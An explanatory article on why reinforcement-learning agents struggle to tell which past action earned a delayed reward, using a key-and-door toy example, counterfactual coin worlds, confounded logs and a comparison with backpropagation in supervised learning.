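# Why a learning agent cannot tell which past action earned a reward

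## What are the agent, the environment and the hidden state?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program acts and receives a number that scores how things are going, and a learning rule changes the program so that high scores become more common. The program isn't given the correct answers, as it would be when learning from labelled examples. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), by Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, lists applications including board games, car driving, climate control and the navigation of balloons in the stratosphere.

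The reward often comes late. A chess program may make sixty moves before it wins, and the win alone doesn't show which moves caused it. Credit assignment means working out how much each earlier action contributed to an outcome. This is hard because a reward may depend on anything the program has done before.

### The loop

The agent is the program that learns and makes decisions, and the environment is everything it acts on. The boundary between them is where the agent's control ends, which can be inside a robot's own body. The robot's motors and sensors usually count as part of the environment, because the agent can send them commands but cannot change how they work.

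The reward also comes from the environment. *A Survey of POMDP Solution Techniques* (Murphy, 2000), a review of methods for agents that see only part of their surroundings, gives a practical reason for this arrangement. An agent that calculated its own reward might reward itself by mistake, for instance when its sensors wrongly showed it at the goal.

Time runs in steps, numbered t = 1, 2, 3, … At step t the agent receives an observation oₜ, whatever its sensors or inputs deliver, and takes an action aₜ. The environment changes, partly because of the action and partly by chance, and the agent receives a reward rₜ, which is a single number. In many tasks the reward is zero at nearly every step. Then the next observation arrives and the loop repeats.

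The history hₜ is the full record up to the moment of choosing:

hₜ = (o₁, a₁, r₁, o₂, a₂, r₂, …, oₜ)

The agent's history contains its past actions as well as its observations. Including the actions matters when the observations leave something out.

A policy, written π, is the rule the agent uses to choose actions. In its most general form, it gives a probability for each available action based on the history, so π(a | h) is the probability of action a after history h. Many agents use much less than the history. An agent with no memory has a policy π(a | o), which depends only on the latest observation o. Some randomness helps during learning, because an agent that always did the same thing in the same situation would never find out what the alternatives were worth. The policy is now usually a neural network, whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called parameters, written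 together as θ.

### States, seen and unseen

What happens next depends on how the environment stands now. A Markov state, written s, is a summary of the present that makes the past irrelevant to predicting the future. Given the state and the action, knowing how things got there adds nothing:

P(sₜ₊₁, rₜ | sₜ, aₜ) = P(sₜ₊₁, rₜ | s₁, a₁, …, sₜ, aₜ)

The left side is the probability of the next state and reward given only the current state and action. The right side is the same probability given everything that came before as well.

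In noughts and crosses, the board is a Markov summary, because the order in which the marks went down doesn't matter. A photograph of a chessboard is not quite Markov, because a king that has moved and come back can no longer castle, and the photograph doesn't show whether it has moved. Adding the castling rights and a few similar facts makes the summary Markov. The property therefore depends on the description one chooses, and adding information can often make a description Markov.

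A Markov decision process (MDP) is the setting in which the agent sees the Markov state. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability P(s′ | s, a) of moving to state s′ after action a in state s, and a rule that determines the reward. Noughts and crosses is an everyday example, provided the opponent, who is part of the environment, also chooses moves based only on the current board. In an MDP the agent needs no memory, so its policy can be π(a | s).

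In most real situations, the agent cannot observe the full state. A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, describes this case. A Markov state exists, but the agent receives only an observation that depends on it, with probability P(o | s). The hidden state consists of the facts that determine what happens next and that the agent does not observe. For example, a parent with a crying baby has to choose whether to feed it. The baby's hunger is hidden, and the crying is the observation. A baby may cry because it is tired, and a hungry baby may lie quiet for a while, so crying is evidence of hunger but not proof. Feeding changes the hunger, which affects how much the baby cries an hour later, so the parent observes the effect of feeding only indirectly.

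Murphy notes that an MDP is the special case of a POMDP in which the observation equals the state. He also describes the characteristic problem of the general case, perceptual aliasing, in which two states look alike but require different actions. Lecture slides by Abel and Herrmann (2025), *Reinforcement Learning Beyond the Markov Property*, give a small example. An agent on a grid of 14 by 14 squares sees only a patch of 7 by 7 squares and the direction it is facing. The patch fits into the grid in 8 × 8 = 64 places, so if the grid were bare, an agent facing north would get the same observation in 64 different states.

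The history is always a Markov state, because it contains everything the agent could know about the past. But it gets longer at every step, so it never repeats within a run, and an agent that treated each history as a new situation would have no earlier experience of it to draw on. Murphy notes that an agent with finite memory has to compress the history into an internal state. This might be the latest observation, the last few observations, or the running summary that a recurrent neural network (one that feeds part of its output back into itself) carries from step to step. This compressed state is not guaranteed to be Markov.

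### Returns, values and gradients

An episode is a stretch of interaction with a start and an end, such as one game or one trip through a maze. Researchers usually assume that an episode's rewards depend only on actions within it, and that the next episode starts afresh. Some tasks, such as controlling a robot throughout a long working life, have no natural breaks, so the designer chooses where to divide them into episodes.

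The return Gₜ is the sum of rewards from step t onward, often with later rewards counted for less:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

The return sums the rewards to the end of the episode, weighted by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. With γ = 1 all rewards count in full, and with γ = 0 only the immediate one counts. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives nine steps later adds about 0.39 to the return. A discount factor below 1 keeps the sum finite when the interaction has no end. The agent tries to find a policy that maximizes the average return over all chance events in the environment and the policy.

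That average, taken from a particular starting point, is a value. For a state s it is

v(s) = E[Gₜ | sₜ = s]

where E stands for the expected value, or long-run average, when the agent follows its policy π. A close relative, q(s, a), is the expected return when the agent takes action a first and follows π afterwards. Values depend on the policy: a winning chess position is worth less to a player who tends to blunder it away. They also differ from rewards. One move before checkmate a chess program may have earned a reward of exactly zero, yet the value of the position is close to that of a win.

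The agent has to learn these averages. Below, "value function" and "critic" both mean a learned prediction of the return, which may be wrong. When the state s is hidden, the agent cannot look up v(s), so its critic must predict the return from an observation or a history instead.

One more term concerns how a policy improves. Write J(θ) for the expected return from the start of an episode under a policy with parameters θ. The gradient ∇J(θ) is a list with one entry per parameter, and each entry gives the rate at which J rises as that parameter increases. It is the direction in which to change the parameters to improve the score. A single step of learning is then

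θ ← θ + α∇J(θ)

with α a small number that sets the size of the step. The formula is simple and the gradient is the difficult part. J is an average over everything that might happen in an environment whose rules the agent does not have, so the agent must estimate the gradient from the episodes it has actually been through.

### Minsky's question

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, posed the credit assignment problem in 1961. He had in mind tasks such as chess, checkers and computer programming. These tasks have a definite criterion of success, but "each ultimate success is associated with a vast number of internal decisions" (quoted by Pignatelli and colleagues). The problem is how to divide the credit for a success among those decisions.

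An obvious first approach is to divide the credit equally among all the decisions. Minsky imagined a chess game that involved a million decisions and asked whether each could get a millionth of the credit. He accepted that this works in machines whose parts are independent enough of one another, but thought that the more independent the parts, the worse the machine would be at solving problems. He also quoted Allen Newell, another pioneer of the field, who doubted that a win, loss or draw alone carried enough information for a program to learn anything in the time available. Both wanted the program to earn credit during the game for reaching subgoals.

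Minsky used a program by a researcher named Friedberg as a cautionary example. The program tried to write other programs for a very simple simulated computer. It generated 64 instructions at random, ran them, and checked whether they did the job, which might be to combine two stored bits and put the result in a given place. After a success, the instructions involved became more likely to appear in the same positions again. The system learned a few extremely simple tasks, but it took about a thousand times longer than pure chance would have. Friedberg's reports attributed this partly to the small steps, since the system changed one instruction at a time. Minsky thought the deeper fault was in credit assignment, because an instruction does nothing useful alone, so credit for a working program can only go to groups of instructions that do something together.

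The question has changed little since. Pignatelli and colleagues collect six later rewordings and find that all share an informal idea of credit, roughly how much an action influenced an outcome. They also find that the mathematical definition remains unsettled, and that different methods measure different quantities but call them all credit.

The broad phrase "internal decisions" covers two problems that later researchers separated. The temporal problem is to determine which action in a sequence deserves the credit. It had its own name by the time of Sutton's dissertation, *Temporal Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning* (1984). The structural problem is to determine which part of the agent deserves the credit, which for a neural network means which parameters. Tavakoli, in *On structural and temporal credit assignment in reinforcement learning*, treats the two problems as halves of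 a single task, making use of experience once the agent has found it. Finding useful experience is a separate task, called exploration.

Suppose a robot picks up a tool in the morning and finishes a repair with it in the afternoon. Temporal credit assignment is the problem of discovering that the morning's action mattered, among the thousands in between. Structural credit assignment is the problem of discovering which of a million parameters made the robot reach for the tool, and how to adjust each of them. Ordinary neural-network training handles structural credit assignment well because everything between a parameter and an action lies inside the network, so we can use calculus to work out how each parameter affected the action. We can't extend that calculation from the action to the reward, because the environment lies between them, outside the network.

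### The key and the door

A toy example shows the temporal problem on a scale that can be worked through by hand. An episode lasts ten steps. At step 1 the agent finds a key and either takes it or leaves it. At each of steps 2 to 9 it chooses left or right, and these choices change nothing. At step 10 it reaches a door, where it has no choice to make. It receives a reward of 1 if it holds the key and 0 if it does not.

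The agent observes only the number of the current step, not whether it holds the key, so its policy can have a separate probability for each of the nine choices. At first, both actions are equally likely at every choice.

| Notation | In the key-and-door example |
|---|---|
| State sₜ | The step number, and whether the agent holds the key |
| Observation oₜ | The step number |
| Action a₁ | Take or leave |
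| Actions a₂ to a₉ | Left or right |
| Rewards r₁ to r₉ | Always 0 |
| Reward r₁₀ | 1 with the key, 0 without |
| Policy π at first | Probability ½ for each option at steps 1 to 9 |
| Discount factor γ | 1, so later rewards count in full |

The hidden state is a single yes-or-no fact. The agent's choice at step 1 settles it, and it stays fixed until the agent reaches the door. The history includes every action, so an agent that keeps its history could recover the fact from that choice. An agent that acts only on the latest observation has no record of the choice.

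Pignatelli and colleagues use a similar toy problem to build intuition, in which the first action alone decides the outcome. Their problem is an MDP, so the agent can see the state its first action led to, whereas here the agent cannot see the key.

An episode has nine choices with two options each, so it can go 2⁹ = 512 different ways. Since γ is 1 and only the last reward can differ from zero, the return Gₜ equals r₁₀ at every step t from 1 to 10.

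## Why can a reward not be traced to the action that earned it?

An agent that reaches the door with the key has made nine choices, and the reward of 1 comes after all of them. The reward is 1 whichever choice earned it, so its value cannot identify that choice. To trace the reward back, the agent would need the rules that determine how its actions change the world, but those rules operate outside the agent and it does not have them.

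### How an early action reaches a late reward

The next state depends on the current state, the action and chance. Write the chance part as a separate input εₜ, a random draw that the agent neither controls nor observes:

sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ, εₜ)

Here f is a fixed rule of the environment, and another fixed rule, rₜ = g(sₜ, aₜ), gives the reward. Mesnard, Weber and colleagues (2020) write both MDPs and POMDPs this way in *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. The form loses no generality, because ε holds all the environment's randomness and the rules can be deterministic.

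Now put each state into the formula for the next one:

s₂ = f(s₁, a₁, ε₁)

s₃ = f(f(s₁, a₁, ε₁), a₂, ε₂)

s₄ = f(f(f(s₁, a₁, ε₁), a₂, ε₂), a₃, ε₃)

After ten steps the intermediate states have disappeared from the formula, and the reward is a function of the first state, every action so far and the noise:

r₁₀ = F(s₁, a₁, a₂, …, a₁₀, ε₁, ε₂, …, ε₉)

F is g with f nested inside it nine times. The agent knows the number on the left and its own actions, but not the noise or F, and often not s₁.

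In the key-and-door example, F is very simple. Let a₁ be 1 if the agent takes the key and 0 if it leaves it, and let kₜ be 1 if the agent holds the key at step t and 0 otherwise. Then k₂ = a₁, k₃ = k₂ and so on up to r₁₀ = k₁₀, so r₁₀ = a₁ and the other eight choices don't affect the reward. This is obvious from the equations, but the agent has only its episodes. The nine choices can be made in 512 ways, and there are 2⁵¹² possible rules for assigning each way a reward of 0 or 1. One episode shows the reward for one of the 512 ways, which leaves 2⁵¹¹ possible rules.

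Repetition helps a great deal if the agent can assume something about F. If it knows that exactly one choice decides the reward and that chance plays no part, there are 18 candidates for F, since any of the nine choices could be decisive and either of its two options could be the good one. A rewarded episode cuts these to nine, one for each choice the agent made. Each further episode with random choices eliminates each wrong candidate with probability ½. Eight wrong candidates remain after the first episode, and on average 0.5 remain after five and about 0.016 after ten.

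### The chain rule through the environment

Calculus shows what the agent would need for a direct trace. Take a case where states and actions are continuous numbers, and hold the later actions fixed. The effect of a small change in the first action on the last reward is then

∂r₁₀/∂a₁ = (∂g/∂s₁₀) × (∂s₁₀/∂s₉) × … × (∂s₃/∂s₂) × (∂s₂/∂a₁)

The product has ten factors, and all ten are derivatives of f or g. None of them belongs to the agent.

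Suppose an agent controls a heater in a cold room. The room's warmth above the outdoor temperature is s. At each step the room keeps 90% of that warmth and the heater adds aₜ, so sₜ₊₁ = 0.9sₜ + aₜ. If the reward is the warmth at step 10, one unit of heat at step 1 adds 0.9⁸, or about 0.43, to it. In a better insulated room that keeps 99%, the same unit adds about 0.92. Even after receiving the reward, the agent can't work out either figure unless it knows how well the room holds heat.

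Having the key is a yes-or-no fact, so it has no derivative, but the same product can be computed using differences. Changing k₂ from 0 to 1 changes k₃ from 0 to 1, so that factor is 1. All the other factors are also 1, so the product for taking the key is 1. For turning left instead of right at step 5, the factor that links the turn to the key is 0, so the product is 0.

Agents usually react to what they observe, so an early action can also affect the reward by changing later actions. For a smooth policy that responds to the latest observation, each of the eight middle factors becomes a sum:

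dsₜ₊₁/dsₜ = ∂f/∂s + (∂f/∂a) × (∂a/∂o) × (∂o/∂s)

The agent can calculate ∂a/∂o because it describes how the agent's own network responds to its input. The other three derivatives describe the environment. Multiplying out the eight sums gives 2⁸ = 256 products, each for a different route from the first action to the last state. Some routes stay entirely in the environment, and others pass through the agent several times.

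In *Reinforcement Learning in Markovian and Non-Markovian Environments* (1990), Schmidhuber called such routes "credit assignment paths" that lead "backwards through the environment". He concluded that a network standing in for the environment must predict all the agent's inputs, not just the rewards, because the paths run through the other inputs too.

The later survey *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (Schmidhuber, 2014) defines a credit assignment path as a chain of possibly causal links between events. A network's wiring diagram shows the links inside the network, but an agent has no such diagram of an unknown environment. It must therefore treat every action as a possible cause of any later input, including any later reward. The key-and-door example has 54 pairs of an action and a later reward, and the action caused the reward in only one of them. An episode with 1,000 actions and a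 reward after each has 500,500 such pairs.

A long delay can involve few causal links, as when the agent holds the key unchanged for eight steps. Many learning methods nevertheless assign credit by time. Schubert (2022), in the master's thesis *Towards Causal Credit Assignment*, describes the usual rule, in which a discount factor gives less credit to actions taken longer before the outcome. With γ = 0.9, the return after taking the key is about 0.39, while the return after the idle turn at step 9 is 0.9, even though the turn did nothing. Schubert adds that when every action in a sequence is necessary, all of them should get equal credit, and that one mistake at the end brings negative credit to all the correct actions before it.

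### What hiding the state adds

If the agent could see whether it held the key, the problem would be much easier. It would then see the Markov state, so at the door its earlier actions would not help it predict the reward any better. It could learn that standing at the door is worth 1 with the key and 0 without it. It could then learn that having the key at step 9 leads to having it at step 10, and work back in the same way to step 1.

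An agent that sees the state must still work out which action got it into the good state, but it can split a question about ten steps into questions about one step each. The example has only 19 states, one at step 1 and two at each later step.

The agent in the example sees only the step number. At the door it always observes "step 10", and with random choices it gets the reward half the time. If it also knew that it took the key at step 1, it could predict the reward with certainty:

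P(r₁₀ = 1 | o₁₀) = ½

P(r₁₀ = 1 | o₁₀, a₁ = take) = 1

The choice at step 1 therefore still matters to the prediction after the agent accounts for everything it can see at step 10. The same is true at every step in between, so the agent can't split the question into two parts at any of them.

A partly informative observation doesn't solve this. Suppose the key, when the agent has it, rattles at half of the steps. A rattle at step 7 proves that the agent has the key, but if there is no rattle, the agent still has it with probability one third, so knowing the choice at step 1 still improves the prediction. The full history leaves nothing out, but at the door there are 512 possible histories and only two possible states.

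### One episode and the average over many

An agent can often tell whether an action raises the reward on average and still have no way to tell whether it earned the reward in a particular episode.

Mesnard and colleagues explain the difference with a medical example. A patient has a full medical state s, which nobody ever knows completely, and a record h, which the doctor can read. Let O(s, 1) be the patient's outcome with treatment and O(s, 0) the outcome without it. The individual effect is

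O(s, 1) − O(s, 0)

and the average effect is the mean of this difference over all patients with the same record. Each patient either gets the treatment or doesn't, so the doctor sees one of the two outcomes and never the other. The missing one is a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened had the doctor acted differently and all else been the same. The average doesn't need it, because the doctor can treat some patients at random and compare the groups.

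More data may never supply the missing outcome. For example, an agent chooses action 0 or 1 while a fair coin, Z, which the agent cannot see, comes up 0 or 1. In world A the reward is Z. In world B it is Z XOR the action, which is 1 if exactly one of the two is 1 and 0 otherwise.

| Coin Z | Action | Reward in world A | Reward in world B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
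| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In both worlds, each action earns the reward half the time. Even if an agent repeats the experiment a million times, choosing its actions however it likes, its rewards look like fair coin flips in both. The worlds differ in what the other action would have done in each episode. In world A, it would have brought the same reward, so the action never made a difference. In world B, it would have reversed the outcome, so every reward was due to the action the agent chose.

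*The Causal Description Gap* (Emadi, 2026) proves a general version of this. If two models disagree about counterfactuals but give identical distributions in every experiment, no number of experiments can decide between them. With m separate pairs like the one above, 2ᵐ different worlds produce the same experimental results, and identifying the real one would take m more bits of information. The experiments in the proof set variables such as the action to fixed values. They don't include rerunning the episode with the same hidden coin result, which some simulators allow and which would distinguish A from B in one comparison.

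Worlds A and B are the two ends of a range. With two actions and a reward of 0 or 1, every episode belongs to one of four types:

- the agent gets the reward whatever it does
- it gets no reward whatever it does
- only action 1 earns the reward
- only action 0 earns the reward

Experiments measure the success rate after each of the two actions. These two numbers generally can't determine the shares of the four types, which have three degrees of freedom because they must add up to 1. *Quantum oracles give an advantage for identifying classical counterfactuals* (2025) counts the degrees of freedom this way for a system of two variables. *Causal Inference Through the Structural Causal Marginal Problem* (2022) derives the family of models that fit the same experiments but differ in the probability that the outcome would have flipped with the other action. When both success rates are ½, that probability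 can be anything from 0, as in world A, to 1, as in world B.

When the success rates are less evenly matched, the range is narrower. Mesnard and colleagues describe a hypothetical drug that raises recovery from one third to two thirds, and three equally common genetic types of patient. In their model I, one type always recovers, another never does, and the third recovers only with the drug. In model II, two types recover only with the drug, and the third recovers only without it. If a patient takes the drug and recovers, there is an even chance that the drug made the difference under model I, and it certainly did under model II. Both models fit the same trial results, so a doctor could not determine which is right even with unlimited trial data.

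The key-and-door example avoids this problem because chance plays no part in it. The success rate is 1 after taking the key and 0 after leaving it. The only mixture of the four types that fits these rates is one in which every episode is of the type where only taking the key earns the reward. An agent that knew the rates could therefore conclude that the key earned the reward in any rewarded episode. In this example the agent has seen too few episodes to know the rates, whereas in worlds A and B the data don't contain the information it needs.

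Which of the two kinds of trouble an agent has depends on what it records. If the record in the key-and-door example omits step 1, left and right at step 5 each lead to the reward half the time, as the two actions do in the coin worlds. The unrecorded key has the same role as the coin. If the record includes the choice at step 1, the reward no longer looks random, because every episode with the key earns it after either turn. Likewise, an agent that could see Z after each episode would soon learn whether it was in world A or world B.

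Mesnard and colleagues argue that this doesn't matter for finding good behaviour. Models that fit the same experiments give all the same average effects and so the same best policy, which means an agent may use a wrong counterfactual without learning the wrong policy. They would choose between such models by convenience. When they estimate the drug's effect patient by patient, the estimates average one third in both models, but for treated patients they are ½ or 0 under model I and 1 or −1 under model II. Because the estimates vary less under model I, Mesnard and colleagues would prefer it whether or not it is true.

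The coin worlds illustrate this: no policy in either world can do better than half, and an agent loses nothing by not knowing which world it is in. But the argument is about averages, so it doesn't show whether an agent's action caused a particular loss.

### When the actor knew more than the record

Average effects are only available under a condition on how the actions came about. An agent's choice at step t must depend on nothing except its recorded history and its own random draws. Take all the episodes that share some history h. The hidden states in them may vary, but the agent's random draw has no connection with them. The episodes in which it chose action 1 and those in which it chose action 0 therefore contain the same mixture of hidden states, like the two arms of a randomised trial. Comparing them gives the average effect of the action. In symbols,

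P(oₜ₊₁ | h, do(a)) = P(oₜ₊₁ | h, a)

where do(a) means forcing the action to be a, and the right side is simply what the agent sees when it happens to choose a. Gasse, Grasset and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Reinforcement Learning using Observational and Interventional Data*, derive this for POMDPs, with the reward counted as part of the observation. The agent must also give every action some chance of occurring after every history.

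In the key-and-door example, the estimated effect of taking the key is exactly 1 once the agent has tried both options. The turns have no effect, but in 100 random episodes the success rates after left turns and right turns will typically differ by about 0.1 through luck. With 10,000 episodes the typical gap falls to 0.01.

Gasse and colleagues illustrate the condition with a door, a light and two buttons. The light is red 60% of the time and green otherwise. Button A opens the door when the light is red, and button B when it is green. A colour-blind person wants to know which button to press. They will find that A works 60% of the time and B 40%, whether they learn from their own attempts or another colour-blind person's, and however often each button was pressed.

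Now suppose the colour-blind person has only a log of the buttons pressed by someone who sees colours. If that person always presses the correct button, every logged press opens the door, so the log gives no reason to prefer A. The log can even make B look better. Suppose the sighted person always presses A on red, but on green presses A half the time out of habit. Button A then opens the door in 75% of its logged presses and B in 100%. A learner who trusts those figures will always press B, which opens the door 40% of the time, whereas always pressing A would open it 60% of the time.

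The hidden colour influenced both the choice of button and the result, which makes it a confounder. If the log had recorded the colour, a learner could work out each button's success rate for red and for green, then average the two, weighted by how often each colour occurs. For button A that gives 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6, which is correct. The learner still couldn't calculate the rate for button B from this log, because the sighted person never pressed B on red.

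Gasse and colleagues are concerned with more serious cases. Doctors may prescribe a treatment mostly to wealthy patients, who can also afford healthier lives. A program that learns from medical records without information on wealth will attribute the effects of wealth to the treatment. Similarly, a driver may brake for someone about to cross before that person enters the narrower view of the car's camera. A program that learns from the camera's recordings could infer that braking makes people appear, and that the way to avoid hitting anyone is never to brake. Either program would discover its mistake if it acted for itself often enough, but it could harm patients or pedestrians in the process. Gasse and colleagues note that logs of people playing Atari games don't have this problem if the learner gets the same picture and sound as the players, who can hardly know anything else about the game.

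The same thing can happen with the key if a logged actor can see whether it has the key, and always turns right at step 5 when it does and left when it doesn't. In a log that leaves out step 1, turning right is always followed by the reward and turning left never is, though the turn has no effect. An agent with a memory can create this problem in its own data if its choices at step 5 depend on what it remembers from step 1 and whoever analyses the data looks only at step 5.

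### When even the sign is undetermined

Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment for language models, proves that a log of this kind may not be enough to tell whether an action helped or hurt. In the proof, Z is a hidden fair coin, the recorded history is always the same, and the actor always chooses the action equal to Z. Every episode ends with a reward of 1. For example, Z could be whether a server is running, which the operator who typed the commands knew but the log doesn't include.

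The log contains the reward for action 1 when Z is 1, and for action 0 when Z is 0. It contains nothing about the opposite combinations, so one may fill them in at will. Here are two ways to do it:

| Hidden Z | Action taken | Reward in the log | Reward for the other action, "helpful" world | Reward for the other action, "harmful" world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

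In the helpful world, action 1 always earns the reward and action 0 earns it half the time, so choosing 1 over 0 changes the reward by +½ on average. In the harmful world, action 0 always earns the reward and action 1 earns it half the time, so the effect is −½. The two worlds produce identical logs, so no method that uses only the history, the action and the reward can determine whether the effect is positive or negative, however long the log is.

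The proof depends on the link between the action and the hidden coin. An agent that tossed its own coin to choose the action would sometimes pick 0 when Z is 1, and in the helpful world it would then get no reward. In the harmful world action 0 always earns a reward, so a single failure after action 0 would distinguish the two worlds. Zhang's case differs in this way from the XOR example, where the agent may choose freely, the average effect is known to be zero, and only the credit for single episodes is unknown.

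Zhang's log omits Z, which the actor knew. Recording Z still wouldn't give a learner the episodes it needs, because the actor never tried action 1 when Z was 0 or action 0 when Z was 1.

Zhang concludes that partial observability is a failure of identification, not just a source of noisier labels. This is right for logs whose actors knew more than the text shows, and for comparisons between episodes that match only in their text. It does not hold for every agent with a hidden state. An agent that learns from its own attempts and records everything its choices depended on can still estimate average effects, although it may need a great many attempts.

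### What counts as credit

So far "credit" has meant roughly the difference an action made. But researchers use the word for several quantities, and these have different values even in the small examples above.

The action value q(h, a), defined here for a history h instead of a state, is enough for choosing the best action, but it includes reward that would have come whichever action the agent took. An agent that already has the key gives a value of 1 to both turning left and turning right at step 5.

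The advantage subtracts what the agent expected before it chose:

A(h, a) = q(h, a) − v(h)

The advantage is 0 for the idle turns, as it should be. Under the initial policy, it is ½ for taking the key, because that action raises the expected reward from ½ to 1. But the advantage depends on how often the agent already takes the key. It falls to 0.1 when the agent takes the key nine times out of ten, and to 0 when the agent always takes it, even though the whole reward still depends on that action.

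Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, start from the outcome and ask how relevant the earlier choice was to achieving it. One version of their measure, for an episode that ended with return z, is

(1 − π(a | h) / P(a | h, z)) × z

The fraction is the action's probability beforehand divided by its probability in hindsight, given the return. The agent takes the key in half of all episodes but in every rewarded one, so taking it gets (1 − ½) × 1 = ½. The idle turns are as common in rewarded episodes as in others, so they get 0. When the return is 0, the formula gives 0 to every action, including leaving the key behind.

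An action's counterfactual contribution is the reward the agent received minus the reward it would have received by taking the other action, with the same chance events and later choices. Of these measures, only this one describes a single episode in the sense of the XOR example.

| Action in a rewarded episode | Action value | Advantage | Hindsight measure | Counterfactual contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
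| Taking the key, when the agent does so half the time | 1 | ½ | ½ | 1 |
| Taking the key, when the agent always does | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Turning left at step 5 with the key | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Either action in world A | ½ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Either action in world B | ½ | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last two rows show that the counterfactual contribution differs between world A and world B. Experiments on the actions cannot tell these worlds apart, so they cannot measure it there. Mesnard and colleagues instead estimate it, taking into account whatever the agent learns later that its action did not influence. In their example, Alice joins a football game in a new city and plays badly, but wins because her partner Megan is very good. Before the game Alice didn't know how good Megan was and put their chances of winning at 50%, so the win looks like an achievement and a simple learning rule reinforces everything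 she did. Once she allows for Megan's skill, the win is about what she should have expected, and her own play gets credit close to zero.

Contributions also fail to add up to the reward when one action's effect depends on another. Suppose the agent also picked up a spare key at step 2. Either key alone would have opened the door, so each action contributes 0 to a reward of 1. If the door instead had two locks and needed both keys, each action would contribute 1, for a total of 2. The Shapley value, from game theory, makes the contributions add up to the reward by averaging each action's contribution over all the orders in which the actions could be added. It gives each key ½ in both cases, so it doesn't show whether the keys were alternatives or both necessary. Calculating it exactly also takes a lot of computation, because it needs the outcome for all 2ⁿ subsets of n actions.

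When there are more than two actions, one must also specify what an action is being compared with. Picking up a key could be compared with leaving it, breaking it, or doing whatever the agent would typically have done. Zhang points out that each choice of reference action defines a different quantity, as does each choice of what happens afterwards. For example, picking up the key has no value to an agent whose policy never goes to the door.

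Which actions get credit also depends on how we define the outcome. If the state at the door also recorded which way the agent had turned at step 9, turning left would be essential for reaching that exact state, even though it was irrelevant to the reward. According to *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (2026), a method called COCOA reduces this kind of spurious credit by measuring an action's contribution to the rewarding event instead of to the state in which that event occurs.

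Pignatelli and colleagues describe a trade-off between how fully a measure captures an action's influence and how easily an agent can learn it from experience. Action values measure how actions correlate with returns. They are comparatively easy to learn and sufficient for choosing good actions, but they can mislead when the environment changes. Causal measures are more reliable under such changes but much harder to obtain. The survey also distinguishes actions that deserve credit from actions that are merely part of a good policy. In the key and door task, a perfect policy can turn left or right at step 5, and neither turn contributes to its success.

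## How does learning from labelled examples avoid the problem?

A labelled example pairs an input with the correct output, so a network that learns from such examples can calculate its own error, and the whole calculation happens inside the network. This leaves only the structural half of credit assignment, the problem of determining which parameters to change after a mistake.

### One labelled example

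Take an email filter with two parameters, w₁ and w₂. Its input x is 1 if a message contains the word "prize" and 0 if it doesn't. The filter computes

h = w₁x

z = w₂h

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

where p is the probability it gives to the message being spam. With w₁ = 0.5, w₂ = 2 and x = 1, h is 0.5, z is 1 and p is about 0.73.

Suppose a person has labelled this message as spam. The loss is a number that measures the error, and a common choice for a spam message is L = −ln p, here about 0.31. Backpropagation starts from the loss and works backwards through the network, multiplying derivatives by the chain rule:

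∂L/∂w₁ = (∂L/∂z) × (∂z/∂h) × (∂h/∂w₁) = (p − 1) × w₂ × x ≈ −0.54

The same method gives about −0.13 for w₂. Training reduces the loss by moving each parameter against its derivative. With a step size of 0.1, w₁ rises to 0.554 and w₂ to 2.013, and the filter now gives the same message a probability of 0.75.

All three factors come from the network or the loss formula, which the programmer wrote, so the learner has them all. This is also true of the longer chain in a larger network. In the chain from an agent's first action to its last reward, by contrast, every factor is a derivative of the environment's rules.

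The label also determines the loss for outputs the filter didn't give. At p = 0.5 the loss would have been 0.69, and at p = 0.9 it would have been 0.11. The learner can calculate these losses without processing the message again. If the task were to sort messages into ten folders, one label would determine the scores of all ten answers.

### The same step with a reward

A supervised update and the simplest policy-gradient update look much alike:

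Supervised: θ ← θ + α ∇log π(y | x)

Reinforcement: θ ← θ + α G ∇log π(a | h)

The supervised update makes the label y more probable for the input x. The reinforcement update makes the action a, which the agent took after history h, more probable in proportion to the return G. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) writes both updates in the same notation and concludes that reinforcement learning for language models mostly looks like supervised learning, except that the model generates its own outputs. When the reward is 0 or 1, the model learns only from its successful outputs.

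In the key-and-door example, suppose each of the nine choices has its own parameter, just as the filter had z. A teacher who knew about the door would label step 1 "take". One such label moves the parameter for step 1 by ½α in the right direction, whatever the agent did.

Without the teacher, an episode in which the agent takes the key and gets the reward moves all nine parameters by ½α, each towards the action the agent chose. Eight of those changes have nothing to do with the reward. If the agent leaves the key, the return is 0 and no parameter moves, even though a correction would help most in this case.

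The two updates differ in three ways:

- **Unknown cause.** The reward doesn't show which action mattered.
- **Untried alternatives.** The reward doesn't show what the other actions would have brought.
- **Self-made data.** The agent's actions change what it will see next, and so what it can learn from.

*Policy Gradients and Variance Reduction*, a set of lecture slides from Oakland University, explains that supervised learning usually assumes independent examples from a fixed source, whereas an agent generates its own data, and each observation is related to the ones before it. A spam filter gets the same training messages however badly it performs, but an agent that has drifted into leaving the key 99% of the time will see only one rewarded episode in a hundred, so it has little chance to learn better. The blog post *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026)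 describes this as a loop in which a bad policy produces bad data, which keeps the policy bad.

### The gradient gap

Demski's *The Credit Assignment Problem* (2019) calls the first two differences together the "gradient gap". A learner needs a direction of change that is more likely than not to be an improvement. According to Demski, learning to predict provides this direction "for free", because moving a prediction towards what happened always counts as an improvement. An agent learning to act lacks such a direction because it doesn't know which actions to credit or what feedback the alternatives would have brought.

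Even if the agent could match every reward to its action perfectly, it wouldn't know what other actions would have earned. Suppose a company makes a profit of $100,000 in a quarter and knows that its chief executive's decisions produced all of it. The company still can't tell whether to reward the chief executive, because other decisions might have earned half as much or twice as much.

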